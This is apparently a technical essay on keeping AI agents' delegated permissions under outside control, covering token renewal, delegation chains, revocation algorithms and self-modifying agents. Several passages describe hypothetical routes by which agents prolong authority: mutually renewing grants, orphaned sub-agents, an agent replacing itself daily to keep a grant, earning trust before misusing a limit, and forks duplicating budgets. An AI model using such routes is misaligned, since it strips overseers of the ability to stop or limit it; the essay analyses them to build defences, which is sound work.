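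A renewable ticket therefore has two end times. By default on a Windows network, a ticket lasts ten hours and can be renewed for up to seven days. If a user logs in at 09:00 on Monday, her ticket lasts until 19:00. Her software must ask for a renewal before then, because the issuer won't renew an expired ticket. Each renewal extends the ticket by up to ten hours, but not past 09:00 on the following Monday, when she has to enter her password again. At each renewal, the issuer checks that the ticket is genuine, renewable and still valid. The standard also allows the issuer to check a list of stolen tickets.

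The ticket can't be renewed past its second end time, but the program that holds it may be able to get a new one. Many server programs run unattended and keep their own secret key in a file, so they can log in again on the seventh day and receive a new ticket with another seven days of renewals. Similarly, the purchasing agent's 17:00 end stops the agent only if a new grant requires something the agent doesn't have, such as the manager's password.

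| Mechanism | Who starts the renewal | What the issuer checks | Absolute end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth refresh token without rotation | The agent | That the token is valid and belongs to this agent | Only if the user or issuer sets one |
| OAuth refresh token with rotation | The agent | The same, and that nobody has used the token before | Only if the user or issuer sets one |
| OAuth client credentials | The agent | The agent's own secret | None by default |
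| SPIRE certificate | SPIRE's helper on the machine | That the program still matches the administrator's entry | None by default |
| AWS role session | The agent, or the platform if the role belongs to a virtual machine | The caller's credentials and the role's trust policy | At most 12 hours per session, none for a series of sessions |
| AWS chained role session | The agent | The caller's credentials and the role's trust policy | One hour per session, none for the chain |
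| Kerberos renewable ticket | The user's software | That the ticket is genuine, renewable and unexpired, and optionally that it isn't on a list of stolen tickets | Yes for the ticket, but a program with its own key can start again |

### How long a permission outlasts its reason

A simple illustrative calculation, not taken from any of the works named here, shows how much the issuer's checks matter. Suppose each token lasts for a time T and is renewed when it expires. The reason for the permission ends at a random moment between two renewals, and from then on the issuer has a probability p of refusing each renewal.

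The current token has on average T/2 left to run. Each renewal that the issuer wrongly approves adds T. The average number of wrong approvals before the first refusal is (1 − p)/p, so the permission outlasts its reason by an average of

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p

With five-minute tokens and an issuer that refuses one unjustified renewal in a hundred, this is 2.5 + 5 × 99 = 497.5 minutes, or about 8.3 hours. With one-hour tokens and an issuer that refuses half of them, it is 30 + 60 = 90 minutes, or 1.5 hours. Although the one-hour token lasts twelve times as long, the unwanted permission ends in less than a fifth of the time. These figures are averages, and individual overruns can be long. With the five-minute tokens, there is a 38% chance that 96 unjustified renewals in a row succeed, giving eight more hours of access.

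Checking more often helps in this model. If a tool renews a five-minute token every two and a half minutes, the issuer has twice as many chances to refuse, and the average overrun falls to about 4.2 hours, including the two and a half minutes left on the last token when the issuer refuses.

The model assumes that a refusal is final. If the agent can ask again, an issuer that wrongly approves 99% of requests will probably approve the second one, so the refusal only delays the agent by a few seconds. The issuer therefore has to record the refusal and apply it to later requests.

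The assumption that each check is independent of the others is more doubtful. A program that applies the same rule to the same information gets the same answer. Suppose the issuer checks only whether the agent has exceeded its spending limit. It will catch an overspending agent at the first renewal after it exceeds the limit, but it will never catch an agent whose project the company has cancelled. If overspending is the reason in 1% of the cases where a permission should end, the issuer refuses 1% of unjustified requests at the first renewal, just as in the model. It never refuses the other 99%, so only an absolute end or a revocation stops those agents.

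The purchasing agent has 15-minute tokens. With a 1% chance of refusal at each renewal, independent checks and no absolute end, its average overrun would be almost 25 hours. If the issuer instead enforces the 17:00 end, and the reason for the permission disappears just after the 10:00 renewal, the average overrun is about 6.1 hours and the longest possible is 7. If the check fails the same way every time, the overrun is always 7 hours. Nearly all of the protection here comes from the absolute end, and renewing more often with the same faulty check would change very little.

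### The Drift token theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by the software firm Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records on their own clients, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025, attackers used stolen copies of the tokens to export large amounts of data. The attackers were human, and Drift's AI neither took part in the theft nor extended its own permissions, so the case is evidence about the tokens rather than about how AI agents behave.

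According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment on AWS and took the tokens for customers' connections. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the incident, that the thefts from Salesforce began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. On 9 August the attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

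On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. That day Salesloft asked customers to reconnect but did not mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google published its warning on 26 August. Two days later it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report in The Hacker News. The true number of victims could lie well between these figures.

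At least twelve days passed between the first thefts and the revocation. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have protected the customers, because the attackers had also taken refresh tokens. Neither Google's nor Salesloft's account gives the tokens' lifetimes or mentions whether the issuers rotated them, so it isn't clear how much the attackers relied on renewal. Rotation could have exposed the attackers if they and Drift had both used the same refresh token.

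Checking whether the permission was still needed would not have helped here, because the customers still wanted Drift to have access. Checking who was presenting the tokens had a better chance, since Salesloft later said that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known set of internet addresses. When a project is cancelled, however, the right program still presents the token but no longer needs the access. To catch both problems, an issuer needs to check both who is presenting the token and whether the permission is still needed.

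Salesloft also could not revoke every credential itself. It could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed secrets that the customers managed themselves. Salesloft told them to revoke each key with the service concerned. Larsen and colleagues add that the attackers searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials, which kept working until their owners replaced them.

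### Token life in the rules for AI agents

The Model Context Protocol's rules of July 2026 also treat short token lifetimes mainly as a defence against theft. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens to reduce the impact of leaks, but doesn't specify a length. It also requires issuers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients. Arcade, a company that connects agents to tools, gives 15 minutes as an example of a short access-token lifetime.

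The issuer decides whether an agent gets a refresh token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client may request one but must not assume it will receive one. The rules leave the issuer's internal workings out of scope. They set no maximum lifetime for a refresh token and don't require the issuer to check at each exchange whether the agent still needs access. An issuer that follows them can therefore act as a strict renewal authority or approve every request.

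The rules also don't cover every agent. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and the rules apply only to connections over the web. When a tool runs on the user's own machine and communicates with the agent directly, it should take its credentials from its local environment. In practice, this may be a fixed key with no expiry date.

The July revision covers refresh tokens in more detail partly because agents work for longer. The Agentic AI Foundation says traditional OAuth systems often assume fairly short interactions between a user and an application, while an agent's task may run for a long time across several systems. A client can ask for a refresh token by adding a permission called offline_access to its request. A tool's server should not ask for this permission on the client's behalf. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind this rule, offline_access reflects the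 client's preference for long-lived access, not a requirement of the tool.

An issuer can't rely only on what a client reports about itself, because a malicious client could register as one that supports refresh tokens to obtain long-lived access. The Model Context Protocol proposal therefore allows issuers to add checks, such as reputation or a list of approved domains, when deciding which clients should get a refresh token at the start.

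*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that agentic AI needs a strong identity foundation. Reliable identities would make it harder for an impostor to renew a stolen permission and would help an administrator find the right permission to revoke. Someone would still have to decide whether a correctly identified agent should keep its permission.

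An agent's permissions can also grow over time. If a tool rejects a request because the agent's token doesn't cover it, the Model Context Protocol rules recommend that the agent request a new token with a wider scope. The agent should ask for the missing permission along with all those it requested earlier, so that it doesn't lose access it needs for other operations. The issuer can refuse some of these permissions. But if it approves each request in full, an agent that needed to read one folder in the morning and write to another at noon can still do both in the evening, and each refresh can renew the larger set.

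## How delegation chains weaken outside control

So far the purchasing agent has placed its own orders. Now suppose it delegates toner orders to a sub-agent, which places them through a separate tool. The permission passes from the manager to the purchasing agent (A), from A to the sub-agent (B), and from B to the tool (C), which contacts the ordering service. If the manager refuses to renew A's permission at 10:15, she probably expects all three programs to stop. Whether B and C stop depends on how they got their permissions and who can extend them.

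### Token exchange

OAuth's standard procedure for passing a permission along is token exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. A program trades a token it has received for another that it can use at the next step:

1. At 10:00 A gives B the job, along with a token that runs until 10:15.
2. B sends this token to the issuer to show on whose behalf it wants to act, and adds a credential of its own to show who it is.
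3. The issuer checks both and returns a new token for use with C. It names the manager as the person behind the request and B as the program acting for her, and it permits toner orders of up to 30 units.
4. C makes a similar exchange and gets a token for the ordering service. This token names C as the current actor and lists B and A as earlier ones.

The issuer takes part in every exchange, so it can refuse one, narrow the scope or set an early end time, and RFC 8693 leaves these choices to it. RFC 8693 treats an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one, though an issuer can add that link itself. Without it, B's and C's tokens may remain valid after the manager revokes A's. Under the standard, an exchange normally produces no refresh token, but the issuer may provide one when a program needs access after the original credential is no longer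 valid. B can use such a token to keep getting access tokens after A has lost its own.

The list of earlier actors doesn't help much, because under the standard the gate must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat the earlier actors as information only. If the company shuts A down at 10:05, a gate that follows the standard can still accept an order from C at 10:10, even though A's name is in the token.

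### What attenuation guarantees

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are credentials that a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The service that will accept the macaroon has a secret key K. It gives the macaroon an identifier, id, and computes a signature:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, id)

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code, from which nobody can work back to the key. To add a restriction, or caveat, cᵢ, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

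σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The holder then passes on the caveats with only the newest signature. Suppose A adds "toner only", "at most 30 units" and "before 10:15" and sends the result to B. B can add more caveats, but to remove one it would need an earlier signature, which it never received. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain, and it accepts a request only if every caveat holds. If the original macaroon permits the set of requests P₀, and Cᵢ is the set of requests that satisfy caveat cᵢ, then after n caveats the macaroon permits

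Pₙ = P₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Adding a caveat to a macaroon can reduce the set of requests it allows but can't expand it. A caveat also can't extend the macaroon's lifetime, since a macaroon with several end times expires at the earliest one.

B therefore can't extend its own macaroon. But A still has the original, which runs until 17:00, and at 10:15 it can make B another by adding "before 10:30" instead. A can do this 27 times before the day ends, and the service learns of each new macaroon only when B uses it. So A, not the manager, decides every 15 minutes whether to renew B's permission. If A carelessly sends B the original, B can renew its own permission in the same way. A credential's caveats limit only that credential, not a broader one that someone else in the chain still holds.

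Macaroons can still keep renewal outside the agents' control. A caveat can require the holder to present proof from a named third party. If the manager's original macaroon contains such a caveat, so does every macaroon that A or B makes from it. The third party can limit each proof to 15 minutes, after which A and B need a new one to keep using their macaroons. This works as long as neither agent controls the third party.

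Attenuation also checks each permission only against the one it came from. If A has 70 units left and allows two sub-agents 40 units each, both permissions are narrower than A's, but together the sub-agents can spend 80 units. The remedy is a shared total, as it is for two orders that arrive at the same instant. Zhou and Zhang propose checking and reserving the remaining quantity in one indivisible step.

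### The right to renew as a permission of its own

*Intelligent AI Delegation* combines attenuation with "meta-permissions", which govern which permissions a particular agent may grant to others. An agent may be able to do a task without knowing enough to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. Before delegating, such an agent may need an external verifier to check the proposal and approve the transfer.

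The right to renew can be treated as another meta-permission. B may be allowed to buy toner without being allowed to authorise anyone else, and A may be allowed to authorise B for 15 minutes without being allowed to extend that time. An issuer that records the right to authorise separately from the right to renew can give A the right to authorise B and reserve renewal for the manager.

Suppose she does let A renew B's permission. The effect then depends on how far ahead A can set the end time. Let e_A be the end of A's current permission and e_B the end of B's. With the rule

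e_B ≤ e_A

a refusal to renew A at 10:15 stops both agents by 10:15. If A may instead choose any end time up to 17:00, it can use its last minute to give B almost seven more hours. A has lost its permission, but if A wrote B's instructions, the same work goes on under another name.

The rule also covers longer chains. If every permission has to end no later than the one it came from, none can outlast the permission at the top. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the grant records in its benchmark, where a parent grant must be in force, allow further delegation and cover the whole period of the new grant. The drawback is extra traffic, because each permission has to be extended separately. When the manager renews A until 10:30, B's permission still ends at 10:15 unless somebody extends it too. One late renewal near the top can also interrupt everything below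 it.

It still makes sense to let A end B's permission early, because A probably knows sooner than the manager when B has finished. Ending it early only reduces what B can do, so A can have this power without becoming B's renewal authority.

### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

Stopping an agent's process doesn't necessarily end any permissions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe a supervising agent that launches sub-agents and gives them tasks. Somebody terminates the supervisor, but the sub-agents keep running with nobody governing them. Reid and colleagues attribute this to gaps in how an organisation manages its agents' identities and lifecycles. This problem can occur only where agents can start other agents.

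One recommended safeguard is recursive shutdown, in which a supervisor signals its sub-agents to stop when it stops. This works in an orderly shutdown, but a supervisor that crashes may send no signal, and a compromised one may withhold it. Sub-agents could be required to receive a heartbeat, a periodic signal from the supervisor, to keep their permissions. Their permissions would then lapse if the supervisor crashed, but a compromised supervisor could keep sending the heartbeat.

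Reid and colleagues also recommend a limited lifespan for each agent, and caps on the number of sub-agents, their requests to other services and their use of resources. The lifespan limit takes effect without a message from the supervisor, but fails if the sub-agent can reset it. The caps limit the harm an orphaned sub-agent can do but don't stop it. Even with these controls, the system still needs a gate that rejects B's lapsed permission.

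A sub-agent may also have passed its work on before it stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The task's controller cancels it, receives confirmation, revokes the token and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

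The protocol gives each root grant a version number, or epoch. To shut a task down, the system retires the current epoch so issuers create no new permissions under it. Each service that could still carry out an action then sets up its own barrier against the old epoch. A coordinator checks that every service has done so and that all messages between them are accounted for. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never changes it to success.

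In Zhu and Wang's tests, which involved no outside providers, two runs that only cancelled the task let an already scheduled action through. So did one run that retired the epoch but set up no barrier. Two runs that did both rejected the action, as did one test with a restart and one with an outdated process. These runs are too few to show how often real services fail this way, but they show that a refusal upstream isn't enough if it never reaches the last gate.

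### Two agents that authorise each other

A delegation chain can also form a loop. Suppose a root R, such as the manager, authorises A to order toner, and A authorises B to do the same. Later B grants the same permission back to A, perhaps to combine two deliveries. If R then withdraws its grant to A, are A and B still authorised?

A plausible rule is that a party is valid if it is a root or if a valid party vouches for it. But two agents can vouch for each other, and a program that checks only each agent's most recent voucher will accept both, even if no root currently vouches for either.

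To state this formally, let S be the set of roots and E the set of grants in force, where (u, v) means that u authorises v. For any set X of parties, define

F(X) = S ∪ {v : (u, v) ∈ E for some u ∈ X}

F(X) contains the roots and everyone who has a grant from a member of X. The rule asks for a set of valid parties with X = F(X), which mathematicians call a fixed point. After R withdraws its grant, E contains only (A, B) and (B, A), and there are two such sets:

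F({R}) = {R}
F({R, A, B}) = {R, A, B}

The rule is therefore consistent with both answers. The greatest fixed point is

νF = ⋃ {X : X ⊆ F(X)} = {R, A, B}

A system reaches it by assuming at the start that everyone is valid and then removing anybody without a valid voucher. A and B vouch for each other, so it removes neither. The least fixed point is

μF = ⋂ {X : F(X) ⊆ X} = {R}

To find who holds authority, the system starts with the roots, adds everyone they authorise, and continues outward until there is no one left to add. It never reaches agents A or B because no chain of grants leads to them from the root R. An issuer needs this test because outside renewal requires authority to come from outside the agents.

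Some memory managers have the same fault. They free an object only when nothing refers to it, so two unused objects that refer to each other are never freed.

Ordinary testing may not reveal which rule a system follows, because both rules give the same result whenever the grants contain no circle. They also agree while R's grant stands, since {R, A, B} is then the only fixed point. A designer can compute validity outward from the roots or, if the issuer can see every grant, forbid circular ones.

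Even with short leases, two agents can keep renewing each other's permissions if each new grant can run for a full 15 minutes. Suppose R's last grant to A ends at 10:15. At 10:10, A authorises B until 10:25. At 10:20, B authorises A until 10:35, and at 10:30 A authorises B until 10:45. They can continue indefinitely without R, even though no grant lasts longer than 15 minutes.

The end-time rule e_B ≤ e_A prevents this if it applies to every grant. At 10:10, A can authorise B only until 10:15, and B can't authorise A beyond 10:15 either. The latest end time in the circle therefore stays at 10:15 unless R acts. If R withdraws its grant before then, the issuer still needs the outward calculation to stop A and B immediately.

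### Timestamps on database grants

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) deals with circular grants in System R, an IBM database. In System R, a user who creates a table can let others read it, add rows or delete them. The user can also attach a grant option, an early meta-permission that allows the recipient to pass the privilege on. The database refuses any attempt to pass on a privilege granted without this option.

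Griffiths and Wade require that revoking a grant leave permissions as they would be if the grant had never occurred. Checking whether a user still has the privilege from somebody else isn't enough, because that person may have received it from the user. Tracing every chain of grants back to the table's creator would solve this problem, but their algorithm avoids the tracing by giving each grant a timestamp.

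When a user loses a grant, the database finds the earliest remaining grant that lets the user pass the privilege on. It revokes every onward grant the user made before that time, then does the same for each recipient who has lost a grant. Applied to the agents, with one more sub-agent D, it works like this:

| Time | Grant | What happens after R revokes its grant to A |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | R to A | R revokes it |
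| 09:05 | A to B | Falls first, because A's only remaining source dates from 09:10 |
| 09:10 | B to A | Falls next, because B has no source left |
| 09:15 | A to D | Survives the first step, then falls because A has no source left |

The method works because a grant can't depend on a later one, so tracing a grant back through the grants that support it always leads to the table's creator.

Timestamps can cut off more users than the outward calculation does. In an example from Griffiths and Wade, user X receives the right to delete rows from B at time 20 and from C at time 30. X passes it to Y at time 25, and B later revokes its grant. The outward calculation would let Y keep the right, since a path still runs from C through X to Y. Under Griffiths and Wade's definition, Y must lose it, because without B's grant X would have had nothing to pass on at time 25. X can restore Y's access with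 a new grant. With 15-minute permissions that will happen at the next renewal anyway, so the stricter rule causes little disruption.

The original mechanism also contained an error, which Ronald Fagin corrected in 1978. If one user granted another the same privilege twice, Griffiths and Wade's mechanism kept only the earlier timestamp. Suppose X gets a privilege from P at time 1 and passes it to Y at time 2. X then gets the same privilege from Q at time 3 and passes it to Y again at time 4. If P revokes its grant, X's earliest remaining grant dates from time 3, so the database revokes the grant X made to Y at time 2. Y then loses the privilege, because the database has no record of the grant at time 4. But Y should keep it, because X could have made that second grant even if P had never granted X the privilege.

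Fagin's version keeps every grant, and he proved the modified mechanism correct. This matters for renewal, which consists largely of repeated grants between the same two parties. An issuer that discards later grants as duplicates could cut off agents that should continue.

Commercial relational databases built on the System R model, but its cascading revocation is disruptive, according to *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997). When an employee changes jobs and loses her old privileges, everyone who relied on her grants may lose access too. The paper proposes a second kind of revocation that leaves those grants in place. For agents, this would let a company replace a supervisor without stopping its sub-agents. However, someone outside the chain would have to take over renewing the sub-agents' permissions, or the replacement would leave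 them orphaned with valid permissions.

### Agents with more than one source of authority

Revocation can also stop an agent that should continue. Suppose the purchasing agent and the travel department's booking agent both delegate to the same price checker. If the manager withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation, the price checker should still be able to work for the travel department.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority. Let G be the graph of delegations and reach(G) the set of agents that a path of delegations connects to a root. If somebody withdraws one delegation e, the agents to stop are

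T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

In words, these are the agents that had a path from a root before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. The price checker is not among them. Liu and colleagues set five requirements for a revocation system:

1. A revocation names a particular delegation, not a whole agent, credential or branch.
2. An agent with another path from a root stays active.
3. An agent that has lost every path loses its authority, even if it runs in another organisation.
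4. A service can check the result from signed evidence it already has, without asking a central authority.
5. The system calculates the effect of simultaneous withdrawals together.

The last requirement matters because separate calculations can miss an agent that should be stopped. Withdrawing either the purchasing agent's delegation or the booking agent's leaves the price checker active, because the other remains. If both are withdrawn together, the price checker has no source left, but a system that calculates each result separately and then combines them stops no agent. In a simulation with 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawn delegations, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The same problem arises when several leases expire at the same moment.

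For their main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. Stopping everything below the withdrawn delegation, as many systems would, gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. Following the chain only within one organisation gave the right result in 49.0%, and it missed at least one affected agent in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation. VERA was right in every case. In 320 selected cases where an agent had another parent, VERA kept the agent active, while the first method stopped it.

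VERA's perfect score is unsurprising, because the test uses VERA's own definition as the correct answer. The other methods' error rates are more informative, but they come from workflows that Liu and colleagues chose. They also examined 47 workflow graphs from other developers' LangGraph applications. Of these, 29 contained loops in the order of work, which are not necessarily circular grants. VERA assumes a graph without cycles and records each pass through a loop as a new event, so Liu and colleagues could replay only the remaining 18 graphs. The branch method went wrong on 54.9% of the delegations in those 18.

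Computing time is not much of an obstacle. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed proof took just under half a second. But VERA doesn't deliver the revocation to the services that need it.

If the shared price checker stays active, it may keep working on the purchasing agent's jobs and present the travel department's permission for them. Zhu and Wang therefore require each continuing job to move, in one indivisible step, to a grant that is sufficient on its own and doesn't depend on the withdrawn one. Jobs that only the purchasing agent had authorised must then stop, even though the price checker stays active.

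VERA's definition also assumes that any one valid path is enough. It doesn't cover permissions that need two approvals, or cases where a manager wants an agent stopped no matter who else supports it. Griffiths and Wade proposed labelled grants for a related purpose. If A labels a grant to X and X passes it on under the same label, A's revocation removes X's onward grant even if X has the same privilege from another source. Bertino and colleagues go further with an explicit denial, which overrides every positive grant until somebody lifts it. Such a denial would also prevent a second principal from mistakenly restoring a permission that the first had refused to renew.

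The right behaviour depends on why the permission ended. If the purchasing agent's project is over, the price checker should carry on with its other work. If the price checker itself has leaked confidential prices, it should stop altogether. An issuer that offers only one kind of revocation will get one of these cases wrong. Revocation methods also need exact definitions. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini found problems in an earlier classification of these methods that could create security risks.

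### Why the issuer has to keep the history of grants

An issuer can't calculate any of these results from a list of current permissions. Choi and colleagues give an example with two possible histories. In one, an organisation authorises agent 1, which authorises agent 2. In the other, the organisation has also authorised agent 2 directly. Each agent has the same permissions in both histories, and the same parties can reach each other through delegation. When the organisation withdraws its grant to agent 1, agent 2 should lose its permission in the first history and keep it in the second.

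Choi and colleagues calculate how much information such a list can hide. Take a root and N agents in a line, each authorising the next. Now add any selection of direct grants that skip forward along the line. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom. Each can still matter later, because if somebody revokes every other grant to an agent, the shortcut alone decides whether that agent remains authorised. The same picture of current access is therefore compatible with at least

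2^(N(N−1)/2)

histories that call for different decisions in future. For ten agents this is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

Recording delegations takes little storage. If nobody can revoke anything, a record for N agents and one right needs about N bits. With revocation it may need about N² bits, which is 125 kilobytes for 1,000 agents. Allowing each agent only one direct grantor reduces this, but then a shared agent can't have a second source of authority. These figures apply where any agent that has a right may also pass it on. Griffiths and Wade had already found that once they allowed revocation, their database had to record who made each grant as well as who received it.

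The missing information is a bigger problem when a language model works from a summary. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. To solve a pair, a model had to get both cases right. When four open-weight models saw only a short extract of events, three solved none of the 16 pairs and one solved two. With a trusted answer from the permission records, they each solved 15 or 16. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history but could solve none with the extract, because the extracts were identical within each pair.

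Models also lost information when they kept the record themselves. Qwen and Gemma updated a limited memory as events arrived, then answered questions about later revocations. Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma solved 61. With an exact record that fitted within the same memory limit, Qwen solved 94 and Gemma solved 88. An agent's own notes are therefore poor evidence of whether its permission, or a sub-agent's, should continue.

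In a further test, Qwen proposed eight unauthorised actions under each of two arrangements. All eight took effect when the system only advised against them, and none did when a gate checked each proposal against a trusted record of grants. The gate blocked the actions without improving Qwen's judgement, and it could do so only because the record showed which grants still had support.

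## Successors, copies and restored versions

An agent that can change its own software may prolong a permission without renewing any credential. Suppose that at 11:00 the purchasing agent rewrites its code for choosing suppliers, starts the new version and shuts itself down. The new version reads the same credential file and keeps placing orders. The issuer receives a familiar name and a valid refresh token, although the program that the manager approved at 09:00 is no longer running.

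The new version is a successor, meaning a changed, copied or restored version of an agent that takes over the agent's work. The company's software might register the successor as a new agent and give it a copy of the old grant. The successor would then start with 100 unspent units and perhaps another eight hours. An agent that replaced itself before 17:00 every day could keep working indefinitely after a single decision by the manager.

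Some agents already change themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, coding agents edit their own code and the system archives the successful variants. More ordinary agents change by storing lessons in memory or acquiring new tools.

### Which changes void a grant

A cautious issuer could void the grant whenever any byte of the agent changes. That would catch every dangerous edit, but it would also stop the agent whenever someone corrected a typo. Voiding the grant only when the agent's list of tools changes is more convenient but misses too much. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* gives the example of a coding agent that finishes testing its code and starts publishing it. The model, instructions and tools stay the same, but the agent's next action changes a shared copy of the code instead of a local one.

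The paper proposes that each grant carry its own list of the changes it can survive. Any other change suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the changed agent can do no more than before. If the manager approved a purchasing agent built on one company's model, a switch to another company's model may need her approval although the spending limit stays the same. The paper sorts the changes worth watching into six overlapping groups. The examples here adapt them to the purchasing agent:

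| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The model, instructions or memory | The agent moves to another provider's model | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Tools and access | The agent gains a tool for bank transfers | Work out again what the agent can do, then narrow its permission or ask for a new one |
| Delegation | The agent starts a sub-agent | Give the sub-agent a narrower permission, tied to its task |
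| The stage of the task | The agent moves from drafting orders to submitting them | Require a separate check before the new stage |
| Trust in its inputs | A supplier's email becomes a standing rule in memory | Track where the rule came from, and review it before important actions |
| Enforcement | Somebody loosens the approval rules or turns off logging | Block actions until an outside party approves the change |

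Two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, adding a software library and editing a settings file might jointly open a network connection. The paper names this as its main open problem. The gate must also be notified of each change. In a case the paper constructs, the agent's software loads a network tool without notifying the gate, and the agent then asks to run a local test. The gate correctly applies its rules to an outdated description of the agent and allows the test, which sends its output to an outside server.

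### Why earned authority needs a fixed ceiling

A changed agent may need more authority than its predecessor, and a company may want to grant it gradually as the agent proves itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* allows this beneath a ceiling that the user fixes when making the grant. Let B be the set of actions under the ceiling and P_prop the set that the system proposes to allow at time t. The agent then gets

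P_t = P_prop ∩ B

Widening the permission requires the evidence specified in the grant, but narrowing it requires none. Only a new grant from the user can replace B, and no evidence from the session can change it.

Suppose the purchasing agent starts with orders of up to 20 units, the ceiling is 100, and each week of correct orders raises the limit by 20. A hostile agent can place correct orders for four weeks and then misuse a limit of 100. The manager can therefore count on the ceiling of 100, but not on the current limit of 20. The paper proves in general that if an agent can produce all the qualifying evidence itself, the analysis can't guarantee any limit below the ceiling. Without a fixed ceiling, the analysis can guarantee only the highest limit the agent can earn, and some schemes remove all limits at their last stage.

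If every limit above 60 needs the manager's countersignature, the agent can't raise its limit past 60 through good conduct alone, and she can rely on that cap until she signs. The weekly record is still useful because it keeps an unreliable agent on small orders, where honest mistakes do less damage.

Past successes stay on the record, so earned authority tends to rise to the ceiling and remain there. The paper suggests dropping any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This lowers the authority an agent typically holds, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, because the agent can earn the permission back the same way.

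The paper gives no general method for choosing the ceiling, which protects little if it is high and interrupts useful work if it is low. The paper reports no measurements and leaves open how to share authority among several descendants of one agent.

### One grant and two acceptable versions

In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang consider what happens when an agent has several descendants. In their example, an agent may submit payments, spend at most 100 units and occupy one production slot, which lets one version act on real systems. The agent produces two new versions with harmless changes, both within the original limits. A rule that checks each version separately gives each of them the original grant, so together they can spend 200 units and run in two slots. Neither approval was wrong by itself, but copying the grant added the extra 100 units.

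Dividing permissions by type can fail too. If one version keeps the right to read confidential data and the other keeps the right to send data outside the company, they can cooperate to send confidential data out, which nobody authorised.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep a ledger that the agents can't modify. Each version's entry contains a serial number that is never reused, the version's parent and earlier ancestors, the outside grant at the root of the line, and the actions, budget and slots assigned to it. The entry also has a fingerprint of the version's code and settings, including its memory policy and the route by which it reaches a model. The ledger adds a receipt for every action that the gate accepts, and calculates the remaining budget from these receipts rather than from the agent's own account of its use.

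When a version tries to place an order, the gate checks that the version is active, that nobody has revoked any of its ancestors, that the order is among its permitted actions and that enough budget remains. The gate makes these checks and charges the budget in one indivisible step.

### Replacement as one transaction

Suppose version 1 of the purchasing agent has spent 30 units by 11:00 and proposes version 2 as its replacement. The protocol works as follows:

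1. The ledger registers version 2, which can run in quarantine for testing but can't place orders.
2. A certifier approves this exact version. To rule out self-certification, its control root must differ from the proposer's.
3. The ledger reserves version 1's remaining 70 units for version 2. In the prototype, version 1 can't make new purchases while the reservation stands.
4. In one transaction, the ledger retires version 1 and activates version 2.

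If step 4 were two separate operations, a crash between them could leave both versions able to order if version 2 had been activated first. If version 1 had been retired first, neither could order, which is safe but stops the work. With one transaction, a crash leaves exactly one version active. The ledger also puts every order either before or after the handoff, so the two versions never both hold the same 70 units.

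Version 1 may have sent an order at 10:59 and lost the reply. If it repeats the request with the same request number after the handoff, the gate returns the original receipt without charging the budget or buying anything again. A different order that reuses that number fails.

### How a fork divides what remains

A fork replaces one version with two or more. The old version retires in the same transaction that activates the new ones, and they share what it had left. Let p be the old version, B_p the budget it originally received and d_p the amount it has spent. Its remaining budget is

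b_p = B_p − d_p

If N is the set of new versions and B_g is the budget of version g, the ledger requires

Σ B_g ≤ b_p, summed over every g in N

In the purchasing example, b_p = 100 − 30 = 70 units remain. If the company wants a 60/40 split and assigns 60 and 40 units, the ledger rejects the fork because the total of 100 exceeds 70. The company can instead assign 60% and 40% of the remainder, which is 42 and 28 units. The total over the life of the grant is still 30 + 42 + 28 = 100.

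The same rule applies at the next fork. If the first new version spends 12 of its 42 units and then divides, its successors share the remaining 30. However many versions the line produces, their combined spending and remaining budgets can't exceed 100. Retired versions' spending still counts toward that total, so an agent can't recover spent money by retiring.

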